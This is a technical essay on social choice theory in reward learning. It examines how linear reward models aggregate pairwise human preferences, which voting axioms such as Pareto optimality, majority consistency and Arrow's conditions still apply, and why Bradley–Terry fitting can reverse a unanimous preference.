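$$Q(m+1, d) = Q(m, d) + m\,Q(m, d-1)$$

Each feasible ranking corresponds to one region of the space of weights. A new painting adds m hyperplanes, one for its comparison with each existing painting, and each hyperplane cuts Q(m, d − 1) of the regions in two. There are two feasible rankings when there are only two paintings or when the paintings have only one attribute. One can calculate the number of rankings in all other cases from these starting values.

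| Candidates | All rankings | Feasible with 1 feature | With 2 features | With 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 2 | 20 | 72 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 |

These numbers are maximums, and coincidences such as three points on a line or two parallel comparison directions reduce them. Ge and colleagues note that, in general, the number of feasible rankings is at most m to the power O(d). For a fixed number of features, it therefore grows no faster than a power of m, far more slowly than the m! rankings that voters could submit in a classical election.

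Five candidates with three features can have 72 of the 120 possible rankings, but with ten candidates and three features, fewer than one ranking in two thousand is feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues' claim that most rankings are unavailable as soon as m exceeds d + 1 is therefore too strong just above that threshold.

With enough features, the restriction disappears, and we can no longer infer where a voter would rank a new candidate. Cover shows that all m! rankings become feasible once d reaches m − 1, again barring coincidences. If A, B, C and D had three features each, a voter who ranked the first three could put D in any of four places, as in Arrow's framework. An embedding in a language model can have thousands of dimensions, so a few judgements by one person will not determine most comparisons with new responses.

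The positions of the points determine which rankings are feasible. Cover notes that if four paintings form the corners of a quadrangle, a judge can rank any of them first. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no judge can rank it first or last, although twelve rankings are feasible in both cases.

Requiring a linear reward can keep a popular compromise from ranking first. Suppose three paintings have attributes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), a fourth has attributes (0, 0), and three judges weight the attributes by (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−1, −2). Each judge ranks a different one of the first three paintings first and the fourth painting second, so the fourth beats each of the others by two judges to one. But every linear reward gives the fourth painting the average of the other three scores, so no linear reward can rank it first. Ge and colleagues construct a similar case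 with seven candidates and three features.

Ge and colleagues also assume that every voter's own ranking is feasible, so the features must be able to express each voter's preferences. With the tax rate as the only feature, this assumption excludes anyone whose favourite is a moderate rate. Adding the square of the rate as a second feature admits such voters. A voter with ideal rate p ranks each rate x by −(x − p)², which equals 2px − x² minus the constant p², so weights of 2p on the rate and −1 on its square reproduce the ranking.

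Cover uses this technique to count rankings by distance from an ideal point in any number of dimensions. For ten tax rates, the formula in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) gives up to 46 such rankings, compared with two when a voter's reward is linear in the rate alone. If the weight on the square may also be positive, the maximum rises from 46 to 90, because some voters can then prefer the rates farthest from a given point.

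Two candidates with equal feature vectors tie for every voter and in every collective ranking, whatever the weights, even if people who met both patients would agree on which one should get the kidney. Neutrality, by contrast, made all unseen candidates tie. When the features can't express a ranking that the axioms require, Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far each candidate's score must depart from its linear value to produce that ranking.

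### Missing features and cyclic majorities

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a second source of error remains even with better features and a more flexible scoring function. They allow the reward to be any function of the features, linear or not.

In their example, a prompt has three responses, described by two binary features as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If a reward uses only the first feature, the first and third responses must tie, so the model predicts an even split where the true split is two to one. Using both features separates all three responses, but the reward still can't match the shares because the majorities form a Condorcet cycle. Each response's reward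 would have to exceed the next one's by ln 2 around the cycle, which is impossible because reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero.

Dong and colleagues turn this into an exact formula for the excess loss, which is the average penalty above that of a model that predicts every share correctly. Let p be the true share for a pair, p̃ the average share over all pairs that the features can't tell apart from it, and q the probability that the reward predicts. Write D(p‖q) for the extra penalty that comes from predicting q when the truth is p. Then

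$$\text{excess loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[D(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information the features discard. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining shares are from any shares a single score can produce.

In the three-response example, the best reward gives all three responses equal scores whether it uses one feature or both. It therefore predicts an even split in every comparison, for a penalty of 0.693 per comparison. Predicting the correct shares would reduce the penalty to 0.637. The difference of about 0.057 is all embedding loss with one feature and all agreement cost with two.

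Dong and colleagues tested the decomposition on synthetic data and on human judgements of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they conclude that a richer representation can make the fit worse.

The decomposition alone doesn't support that conclusion. The theory assumes that each richer representation keeps every distinction the poorer one makes, so any reward built on the poorer features is also available with the richer ones. If the reward is fitted perfectly, adding features can't increase the smallest possible total error. Any rise must come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or the theory's limit on reward differences. The formula does show that better features can't remove the part of the error that comes from cycles.

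### Is a linear reward realistic?

For language models, the features come from a neural network that converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A final layer typically computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. Ge and colleagues observe that the reward is then linear in the embedding, as long as the embedding stays fixed. According to Dong and colleagues, developers usually train the embedding and the scoring function together, so treating the embedding as fixed is a simplification.

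Assuming that preferences are linear in an embedding is less restrictive than assuming they are linear in a response's raw attributes, such as its length. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* makes this point about feature maps in general, and adding the squared tax rate as a feature is a simple example. The question is whether real embeddings contain the features needed to represent voters' preferences.

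Hollender and Kraiczy call linearity a simplifying assumption and motivate it with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their embedding spaces. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which applies to all the features a network uses, from a weak version, which applies to some.

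Good evidence supports the weak version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers found single directions that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness or refusal. Altering a model's internal state along such a direction changed its behaviour accordingly. But the paper describes the strong version as almost certainly false for language models, because some features share directions or lie on curved surfaces. It adds that evidence for one feature doesn't justify the same conclusion about another.

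One of the survey's counterexamples is the days of the week, which some models represent as points on a circle. Suppose a voter's reward is a weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates. The reward is highest at one point and falls on both sides, so the voter's two favourite days must be neighbours, and no voter vector can represent someone who likes Mondays and Thursdays best. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) argues in response that the concept may be curved while each instance, such as Monday, remains linearly separable from the rest. If each day had an independent direction, any ranking of the days would be feasible, but a voter's judgement on Monday and Tuesday could not be used to predict their view of Thursday.

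A network can also store many more features than it has neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if each feature must be linearly readable. But a linear reward on a d-dimensional embedding still has only d weights, so Cover's limits apply no matter how many features the network stores in those dimensions.

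*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. The voting model needs one weight vector to account for everything a voter prefers, which experiments on single concepts don't test. A person may prefer short answers to simple questions and detailed answers to hard ones. A linear reward can express this only if the embedding contains a feature such as "about as long as the question requires".

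Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters, and argue that the linearity assumption is more realistic for them than for human annotators. A principle is closer to a single concept, which is what the experiments have studied.

A direct test of linearity checks whether some weight vector fits all of one person's choices. This test can't reject linearity if the comparison directions are linearly independent, because some weight vector will then fit any set of answers. With a thousand-dimensional embedding, several hundred comparisons from one person could easily fail to contradict the model, and many preference datasets contain far fewer per person.

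## Which voting axioms can still be stated, and for which candidates?

Pareto optimality applies to every pair of candidates. In a classical election, all the candidates are on the ballot. Once candidates have feature vectors, the axiom could cover only the candidates that voters judged, or every point in feature space. The second version is stricter, and a rule that sees only ballots can't always guarantee it.

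### Axioms on the judged candidates

Ge and colleagues use the narrow version, in which Pareto optimality is the classical axiom restricted to judged candidates. They add a feasibility condition to pairwise majority consistency, so the rule must output the ranking that agrees with every majority whenever that ranking is feasible.

The four paintings and three judges from the discussion of feasible rankings show why the axiom needs this condition. The majorities form no cycle and put the painting at (0, 0) first, then those at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). But no linear reward can put (0, 0) first, so every linear rule would fail the axiom without the condition. With the condition, the axiom doesn't constrain the output for this profile. Hollender and Kraiczy leave the condition out of their definition for observed comparisons, so on a literal reading no linear rule can satisfy that definition.

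Pareto optimality needs no such condition. Every voter's own ranking is feasible and respects all unanimous preferences, so at least one acceptable output always exists. A similar argument works for majority consistency, another axiom that Ge and colleagues consider. Under this axiom, if more than half of the voters rank a candidate first, the output ranking must also put that candidate first. Any of those voters' own rankings is feasible and meets this requirement.

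Another axiom, winner monotonicity, requires that if the output ranks a candidate first and a voter then moves that candidate up, the candidate stays first. But ballots must be feasible rankings. If three or more candidates differ in only one feature, no voter can move one of them up and leave the others in the same order, so the axiom never applies.

These definitions assume that all voters have judged the same candidates. Hollender and Kraiczy also allow each voter to have a separate list of comparisons, and Pareto optimality then applies only to comparisons that appear on every list. If the voters are annotators who each see different pairs, no comparison appears on every list, so every rule satisfies the axiom, even one that contradicts every annotator.

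### Axioms on every comparison direction

Because a linear voter's choice depends only on the comparison direction, Hollender and Kraiczy state a second pair of axioms about directions, which cover comparisons that nobody has made. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the voter vectors and θ the output. Pareto optimality over the whole space requires, for every direction x,

$$\langle v_i, x\rangle > 0 \ \text{ for all } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \langle \theta, x\rangle > 0.$$

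Pairwise majority consistency has "for more than half of the voters" in place of "for all i". A rule satisfies the axiom if it outputs such a θ whenever one exists, so the definition already includes the feasibility condition.

If the possible candidates fill any region of the feature space, however small, then for every direction that region contains two candidates whose difference points that way. Real responses are separate texts, and there may be directions in which no two of them differ. In that case, the axioms require more than a reward model strictly needs.

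In the kidney example, one respondent weights decades and dependants at (1, 0.5) and another at (1, 0.9). Both rank the judged patients C, A, B. Any collective reward that values a dependant at between a third of a decade and a full decade gives the same ranking, so it satisfies the narrow version of Pareto optimality. Suppose the collective reward has weights (1, 0.4). Two new patients then arrive: E, who would gain 11 years and has two dependants, and F, who would gain 20 years and has none.

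| | Reward of E | Reward of F |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent with weights (1, 0.5) | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Respondent with weights (1, 0.9) | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Output (1, 0.4) | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Both respondents prefer E, but the collective reward puts F first.

No rule that uses only the ballots on A, B and C can guarantee that such violations won't occur. The two-electorate argument applies again. If every voter has weights (1, 0.5), the wide version permits only positive multiples of that vector, and the same is true of (1, 0.9), but the two electorates cast identical ballots. Hollender and Kraiczy can test rules against the wide axioms because they assume comparisons in every direction, which would reveal the direction of each voter's vector.

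### A margin, and an average in place of a majority

Dai and Fleisig also cover unseen candidates, and they extend the axioms to unseen voters by treating the annotators as a sample from a population. They add a margin ε because very small preferences may not matter much. Their unanimity condition requires that if every voter's reward for a exceeds their reward for a′ by more than ε, the collective score for a must also exceed the score for a′ by more than ε. Their consistency condition requires that if the rule puts a ahead of a′ by more than ε when applied to any sufficiently large group of voters, it must also put a ahead by more than ε when applied to all of them.

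In an unbounded space, the margin makes little difference. If all voters prefer a direction, two candidates far enough apart in that direction exceed any margin, so a linear reward must still increase in that direction. The margin matters when candidates stay within a bounded region. With ε = 0.2, for example, the unanimous preference for E over F would no longer count, because one respondent's rewards for the two differ by only 0.1.

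The condition that Dai and Fleisig call Condorcet consistency is based on the voters' average rewards. If the average reward for a exceeds that for a′ by more than ε, the collective score of a must also exceed that of a′ by more than ε. The average can disagree with the majority, although Dai and Fleisig say it captures the idea of majority preference. Suppose three respondents put weights of (1, 0.8), (1, 0.8) and (1, 2) on decades gained and number of dependants. Patient A would gain one decade more than B and has one dependant fewer, so the respondents' rewards for A exceed those for B by 0.2, 0.2 and −1. Two of the three prefer A, but the average difference is −0.2, so with ε = 0 the condition requires B to score higher.

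The condition also depends on the lengths of the voter vectors. Multiplying the first respondent's weights by ten changes none of that person's preferences, but it raises the average difference to 0.4 and reverses the requirement. With no margin, the condition determines the whole collective ranking whenever the average voter vector isn't zero, because every pair that the average vector doesn't tie must follow its order. It is therefore a utilitarian axiom, and preferences based on averages never form a cycle, though majority preferences can.

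### Unanimity requires a weighted sum of the voters

Pareto optimality over the whole space has an equivalent form that is easier to check. Suppose there is at least one direction x₀ that all voters prefer. Then an output θ satisfies the axiom exactly when

$$\theta = \lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_n v_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \text{ not all zero.}$$

In other words, θ must be a nonzero vector in the cone that the voter vectors generate.

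If θ has this form and every voter prefers x, then ⟨θ, x⟩ is a sum of nonnegative terms, at least one of which is positive. The converse uses Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities. By the lemma, if θ is outside the cone, there is a direction y with ⟨vᵢ, y⟩ ≥ 0 for every voter but ⟨θ, y⟩ < 0. Some voters may be indifferent to y, so we add a small positive multiple δx₀. Every voter then strictly prefers y + δx₀, but ⟨θ, y + δx₀⟩ is still negative for small enough δ, which violates the axiom. Finally, θ can't be zero because the axiom requires ⟨θ, x₀⟩ > 0.

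For the two kidney respondents, the cone contains the weights that value a dependant at 0.5 to 0.9 of a decade. The outputs (1, 0.4) and (1, 0.95) are outside the cone, although both rank the judged patients correctly.

If no direction has unanimous support, any output satisfies the axiom. This happens whenever two voters have exactly opposite vectors. Hollender and Kraiczy note that agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, which is one reason they consider the axiom more relevant to a few written principles than to a crowd. The chance of agreement also depends on the number of features. If voter vectors point in uniformly random directions, J. G. Wendel's theorem of 1962 gives the probability that some direction has unanimous support. It is about 2 per cent for ten voters and two features, and exactly one half for 2,000 voters and 1,000 features. So in a large embedding,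 the axiom can still restrict the output even when there are many voters.

John Harsanyi proved a similar result about lotteries in 1955. If a lottery's feature vector lists the probability of each outcome, and a voter's weights are the utilities of the outcomes, then the weighted sum is the lottery's expected utility. Expected-utility preferences are therefore a special case of linear preferences. According to Brandl and Brandt's *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), the theorem needs only Pareto indifference, which means that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, up to a constant. Pareto indifference alone would allow negative weights, but Pareto optimality rules them out if there is a pair of lotteries on which everyone agrees.

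Neither result determines the weights. Brandl and Brandt point out that Harsanyi considers only a single profile, so the weights may depend on what people prefer. The cone criterion also accepts a rule that gives one voter all the weight, or one that favours a different voter in each profile. Equal values of λ don't ensure equal treatment, because the length of a voter's vector can't be determined from a ranking.

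One remedy in the lottery setting, relative utilitarianism, rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. This isn't possible for a linear reward on an unbounded feature space, because it has no highest or lowest value. One could instead scale every voter vector to length 1, but the result would depend on the units of the features. For the two kidney respondents, adding the scaled vectors makes a dependant worth 0.68 decades if the first feature is measured in decades, and 0.64 decades if it is measured in years.

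### Majorities over the whole space

A direction has majority support exactly when more than half of the voters prefer it. An output is therefore majority-consistent over the whole space exactly when it satisfies the cone criterion for every majority whose members all prefer some common direction. With three voters, any two form a majority, so θ must be in the cone of every pair who aren't exact opposites.

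Suppose there are two features, and we add a third kidney respondent with weights (1, 0.55). The three pairs of respondents require the collective value of a dependant, as a fraction of a decade, to be between 0.5 and 0.55, between 0.55 and 0.9, and between 0.5 and 0.9. Only 0.55 satisfies all three, so the output must be a multiple of the median respondent's vector. This remains true if the respondent who values a dependant at 0.9 changes that value to 5.

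More generally, if the number of voters is odd and all their vectors lie strictly on one side of a line through the origin, the median vector by angle is majority-consistent. Any majority either includes the median voter or has members on both sides of the median, so its cone contains the median vector. This result is closely related to Black's median result for single-peaked preferences.

With three features, the three voters' vectors can be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The cone of v₁ and v₂ and the cone of v₂ and v₃ then have only the multiples of v₂ in common. Of these, only zero is also in the cone of v₁ and v₃, so there is no majority-consistent vector.

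To see what goes wrong, suppose each of three voters cares about only one feature, and each about a different one.

| Candidate | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| R | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Two of the three voters prefer Q to P, two prefer R to Q, and two prefer S to R, but all three prefer P to S. No reward can follow every majority, because the first three majorities together require it to rank S above P, and the unanimous preference requires it to rank P above S.

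The same happens with any larger number of voters whose vectors are linearly independent. Each θ can be written as a weighted sum of those vectors in at most one way. For every voter there is a majority that excludes them, so every voter's weight must be zero and no majority-consistent vector exists. The axiom applies only when such a vector exists, so every rule satisfies it here. When an embedding has more dimensions than there are annotators, their vectors will almost always be independent unless some coincide.

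For majorities, satisfying the wide axiom doesn't guarantee satisfying the narrow one. If a vector is majority-consistent in every direction, it also agrees with all majorities among the judged candidates. But if no such vector exists, the wide axiom requires nothing, while the narrow axiom may still require a feasible majority ranking of the judged candidates. This would happen in the table above if the voters had judged only P, Q and S.

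Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency over all directions is desirable even when it applies. Suppose a share p of the voters has one vector and everyone else has another. The output must be a multiple of the first group's vector if p is slightly above one half, and of the second group's if p is slightly below. With 51 respondents at (1, 0.5) and 49 at (1, 0.9), the axiom sets the value of a dependant at 0.5 of a decade, but if two respondents change sides, it jumps to 0.9. They suggest that an output between the two groups may be preferable in many applications. Every such compromise satisfies Pareto optimality. A classical election has a similar jump when 51 per cent of voters submit the same ranking, but rankings offer fewer intermediate outcomes than continuous weights.

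### Does Arrow's theorem still apply?

Mishra's list of conditions for Arrow's theorem omits unrestricted domain, which linear preferences violate. The preferences in Mishra's own model violate it too, because the reward of a conversation is the sum of the rewards of its prompt-and-response steps. A rater who prefers step s followed by t to step s′ followed by t must also prefer s followed by u to s′ followed by u. Some rankings of conversations are therefore impossible, so the theorem doesn't apply in its usual form.

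The impossibility still holds, however, because a weaker domain condition is enough. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (2014) requires only that, for any three candidates and any list of preferences over them, some permitted profile contains that list. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that a linear reward can produce any differences in reward among three candidates that don't lie on a line. Any list of preferences over three such candidates is therefore possible.

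So if there are at least three judged candidates and no three lie on a line, every rule that satisfies Pareto optimality and independence has a dictator. This is true even for ten candidates with two features, where very few rankings are feasible. The text embeddings of three different responses will almost never lie exactly on a line.

With a single feature, all candidates lie on a line and the theorem fails. Each voter ranks the candidates either from most to least of the feature or from least to most, and adopting the majority's ranking satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

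With two or more features, the whole feature space still has a dictator, even though it contains many triples on a line. For any two pairs of candidates {a, b} and {c, d}, there are two more points e and f such that neither {a, b, e, f} nor {c, d, e, f} has three points on a line. By the result above, each set of four has a dictator. Both dictators decide the order of e and f, so they must be the same voter, who also decides between a and b and between c and d. This holds for any two pairs, so the same voter decides every pair.

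Economists have proved related results for other kinds of structured preferences. According to Brandl and Brandt, Kalai and Schmeidler showed in 1977 that Arrow's impossibility holds for expected-utility preferences over lotteries if there are at least four alternatives, and Hylland removed their continuity assumption in 1980. These theorems model the problem differently, and not all of them follow from the argument above. Brandl and Brandt, for instance, use a weaker independence condition that applies to all lotteries over a set of alternatives together instead of to each pair of lotteries separately.

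Le Breton and Weymark (2000) prove in *Social Choice with Analytic Preferences* that Arrow's axioms are also inconsistent when candidates differ on several dimensions and each voter prefers the candidate nearer to their ideal point. Brandl and Brandt quote a later survey in which Le Breton and Weymark write that, among economic restrictions, the only satisfactory way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is a one-dimensional set of options with single-peaked preferences.

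Brandl and Brandt find two other ways to avoid the impossibility, but neither suits a reward model. If preferences over lotteries must follow expected utility, their conditions, together with equal treatment of voters, require every voter to sort the alternatives into two classes, good and bad. Approval voting, which counts how many voters consider each alternative good, is then the only possible rule.

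Their other option is to give up transitivity. In their example, 100 delegates vote on four budgets, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The delegates may also mix the budgets. To compare two mixes, we draw a budget at random from each and ask a random delegate which one they prefer. The group prefers the mix whose budget is more likely to be chosen. The best mix is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, because the group prefers no other mix to it. But these collective preferences contain cycles, which no reward function can represent.

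Mishra's conclusion is therefore right for nearly all sets of candidates with linear preferences, although the argument is missing a step. The conclusion matters less for preference learning than it may seem to, because any method that predicts preferences about unseen candidates from judgements on other pairs already violates independence.

Amartya Sen's theorem on individual rights, which Mishra also applies, doesn't rely on independence. Sen proved that with an unrestricted domain, no rule can satisfy Pareto optimality and also let each of two people decide one comparison that concerns only that person. The example Mishra gives doesn't produce this conflict. In it, one rater ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2, and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. The first rater decides between statements 1 and 3, and the second between 2 and 3. Choosing statement 2 respects both rights,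 and no other statement is better for both raters.

Restricting preferences to linear ones doesn't avoid Sen's theorem either, because a conflict is still easy to construct. Sen's example of a private matter was the colour of one's walls. Suppose two neighbours each give their own pink walls a weight of 1 and the other's pink walls a weight of −3. If each neighbour may decide the colour of their own walls, both features must have positive weights in the collective reward, so two pink houses score higher than two white ones. But each neighbour gives two pink houses a reward of −2 and two white ones a reward of 0, so both prefer white.

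### Clones as near-duplicates

Independence of clones needs a new definition, since the classical one depends on how every voter ranks the clone. Halpern and colleagues explain that clones matter for language models because sampled responses tend to cluster around a few answers, so the same answer can appear in many wordings. The number of wordings reflects the sampling more than anyone's preferences. If every response can receive its own reward, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, which is sensitive to clones.

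Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, define clones by distance. A procedure is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that whenever a response y′ is added within ε of an existing response y, the rewards of y and y′ differ by at most δ and the reward of every existing response changes by at most δ.

Two candidates can meet either definition without meeting the other. If three candidates have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 100, every voter ranks the candidates at 1 and 100 next to each other, so those two are clones in the classical sense even though they are far apart. Candidates at 0.20 and 0.21 are near-duplicates, but they are not classical clones if a third candidate is at 0.205, because every voter ranks that candidate between them.

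Standard Bradley–Terry fitting fails the new axiom, so Procaccia and colleagues modify it by weighting the responses. Each response's weight is the share of the response space that is closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. For example, if responses are points between 0 and 1 and the candidates are at 0.2 and 0.8, each has a weight of 0.5. Adding a near-duplicate at 0.21 gives the three candidates, from left to right, weights of 0.205, 0.3 and 0.495. The two near-duplicates have a combined weight of 0.505, only slightly more than the 0.5 that the original had alone.

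The guarantee depends on what counts as close, and Halpern and colleagues stress that someone must still choose the embedding, the distance measure and the space of responses. The theorem also assumes that the share of annotators who prefer one response to another changes gradually as the responses change. This is plausible if annotators choose with Bradley–Terry noise, because they split almost evenly between two nearly identical responses. Voters in linear social choice need not split this way, because their choices depend only on the direction from one candidate to the other. All of them may prefer y to y′ however close the two are.

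### Axioms about a top candidate

A linear reward with nonzero weights has no maximum on an unbounded space, since moving further in the direction of the weights always raises it. No voter then has a favourite among all possible candidates, so a rule can't be required to put a majority's favourite first. That requirement still makes sense for a list of judged candidates. It also makes sense if every feature vector has length 1, for example, since each voter's favourite is then their own weight vector scaled to that length.

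Dai and Fleisig reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that choosing a single winner is no longer the main objective in preference learning, so neither the majority axiom nor resolvability, which forbids ties, has a clear translation.

| Axiom | With feature vectors | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Carries over | It can apply to every comparison direction |
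| Non-dictatorship | Carries over | Nothing, because it concerns the voters |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Carries over | Nothing, but it still rules out predictions from other pairs |
| Unrestricted domain | Needs restating | The rule must accept every list of voter vectors, and so only feasible rankings |
| Pairwise majority consistency | Needs restating | It applies only if some linear reward agrees with the majorities |
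| Neutrality | Needs restating | Candidates keep their feature vectors when they swap names, so unseen candidates need not tie |
| Independence of clones | Needs restating | Distance between feature vectors replaces adjacency on the ballots |
| Winner monotonicity | Needs restating | It covers only changes that leave a ballot feasible, and it needs a top candidate |
| Majority's favourite comes first | Loses its sense in an unbounded space | No candidate has the highest reward |
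| Resolvability | Loses its sense over the whole space | With two or more features, every linear reward leaves infinitely many pairs tied |

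## Why can the usual fitting method reverse a unanimous preference?

Bradley–Terry fitting preserves unanimous preferences as long as each candidate's reward can be set independently. If the rewards must be weighted sums of features, the same fit can rank b above a even though every voter prefers a to b.

### Fitting without features

In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) examined the version without features. One case they had in mind was a kidney-exchange study in which researchers pooled many Mechanical Turk workers' answers and fitted a reward to each patient profile. Because people whose answers are pooled may disagree, Noothigattu and colleagues asked which axioms the fit still satisfies.

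Pareto optimality holds when every voter ranks all the candidates. Suppose every voter prefers a to b. Anyone who ranks b above a third candidate x then also ranks a above x, so a does at least as well as b against every other candidate. If the fit gave b the higher reward, swapping the two rewards would make the choices between a and b more probable under the model and the choices involving other candidates no less probable, so the original fit was not the best one.

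When some pairs have few comparisons, the axiom needs more careful wording. Suppose A beat B in all 100 of their comparisons, B beat C in their only comparison, and C beat A in theirs. If the winner of every undisputed pair had to get at least as high a reward as the loser, all three rewards would have to be equal, despite A's 100 wins. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore apply the axiom only when candidate X beat Y more often than Y beat X, and X also has more wins and fewer losses than Y against every other candidate.

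The usual fitting method violates pairwise majority consistency. In one example, A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 10 to 1. The majorities rank the candidates A, B, C, but the fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.32 for B and −1.26 for C, so B comes first. It can also be proved that each additional answer favouring B over C can only raise B's reward relative to every other candidate's. After enough such answers, B overtakes A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

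The example has eleven comparisons of B with C and only five of each other pair, but comparing every pair equally often doesn't prevent the failure. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fit then ranks candidates by Borda count. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, a free reward parameter for each candidate, and the usual small penalty on squared rewards.

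To see why this is true, let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer a to b, and write σ(x) for 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the probability the model assigns to a reward difference of x. At the smallest total penalty, the derivative with respect to r(a) is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) + \lambda\, r(a) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

where λ is the strength of the extra penalty. The right-hand side is a's Borda count, up to a constant factor. Now add σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides. The left-hand side becomes h(r(a)), where h(x) is the sum of σ(x − r(c)) over all candidates c, plus λx. This function is the same for every candidate and increases with x, so a candidate with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

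Free rewards therefore share the Borda count's strengths and weaknesses. Noothigattu and colleagues sampled datasets on three candidates in which majorities always favoured A over B, A over C and B over C, with the size of each majority drawn uniformly. The Bradley–Terry fit differed from the majority ranking in 16.6 per cent of them, which matches the Borda count's exact frequency of one in six.

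The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. If an option's number a is below 0.8, everyone's utility for it is a. From 0.8 upwards, half of the people have a utility of 2a and the other half have a utility of 0. The average utility is always a, so the option at 1 has the highest average. But it wins only 55 per cent of the time against a randomly chosen rival, the same as the option at 0.45, while the options just below 0.8 win almost 90 per cent of the time. The fitted rewards closely followed these winning rates rather than the averages. Ranking by Borda count still can't reverse a unanimous preference, because a candidate that every voter prefers to b always has a higher Borda count than b.

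### Six candidates with two features

When rewards are computed from features, the swap in the first proof may be impossible. There may be no weight vector that exchanges the rewards of a and b and leaves every other reward unchanged.

Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that minimises a total penalty fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency if its penalty function meets two conditions. The function must be either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex, and it must somewhere take a smaller value than it does at a reward difference of zero. Without the second condition, the zero vector, which ties all the candidates, would already be optimal. The theorem applies to Bradley–Terry fitting and to other common choices such as the hinge loss. It assumes that each voter has ranked all the judged candidates, so the failure doesn't come from incomplete ballots.

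The construction starts with candidates A at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0), and adds a nearby copy of each. A′ and B′ lie a small distance e to the left of A and B, and C′ lies at (−e, 2e). Two thirds of the voters have the voter vector (1, 1), and one third have (−1, 0). The numbers below are for e = 0.05 and three voters, two with the first vector and one with the second.

| Candidate | Features | Reward for the two voters with (1, 1) | Reward for the voter with (−1, 0) | Borda points | Fitted linear reward |
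|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 10 | 0.94 |
| A′ | (1.95, 1) | 2.95 | −1.95 | 9 | 0.92 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 8 | 0.53 |
| B′ | (0.95, 1) | 1.95 | −0.95 | 7 | 0.51 |
| C′ | (−0.05, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 7 | −0.007 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

All three voters prefer C′ to C. If each candidate could have its own reward, the fitted rewards would follow the Borda points and put C′ well ahead of C. But the best linear reward, with weights of about (0.41, 0.13), puts C ahead of C′. The fitting method also fails pairwise majority consistency, because some linear reward produces the ranking A, A′, B, B′, C′, C, which agrees with the majority on every pair.

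As e shrinks, the copies merge with their originals, and only the rewards of A, B and C matter. Two thirds of the voters prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. By the same condition as before, the model's predicted shares for each candidate must add up to the actual ones. For B, this means that A is as far above B as B is above C. If t is that common gap, the condition for A is

$$\sigma(t) + \sigma(2t) = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

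which gives t ≈ 0.47. The direction from B to A is (1, 0), so the first weight must be 0.47. The direction from C to B is (1, 1), so the two weights must also add up to 0.47. The second weight is therefore zero, and the fitted vector tends to (0.47, 0).

For the two majority voters, the gap between A and B is 1 and the gap between B and C is 2. But the ballots contain only rankings, so the fit infers the gaps from the vote shares. Since the shares are two to one for all three pairs, it spaces the candidates evenly and attributes everything to the first feature. C′ has a slightly lower first feature than C, so it scores slightly lower.

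The limit vector (0.47, 0) lies outside the voters' cone, so it violates at least one unanimous preference. Every vector in the cone has the form λ(1, 1) + μ(−1, 0), where neither λ nor μ is negative. The second entry of this sum is λ, so the sum equals (0.47, 0) only if λ = 0 and μ = −0.47, but μ can't be negative.

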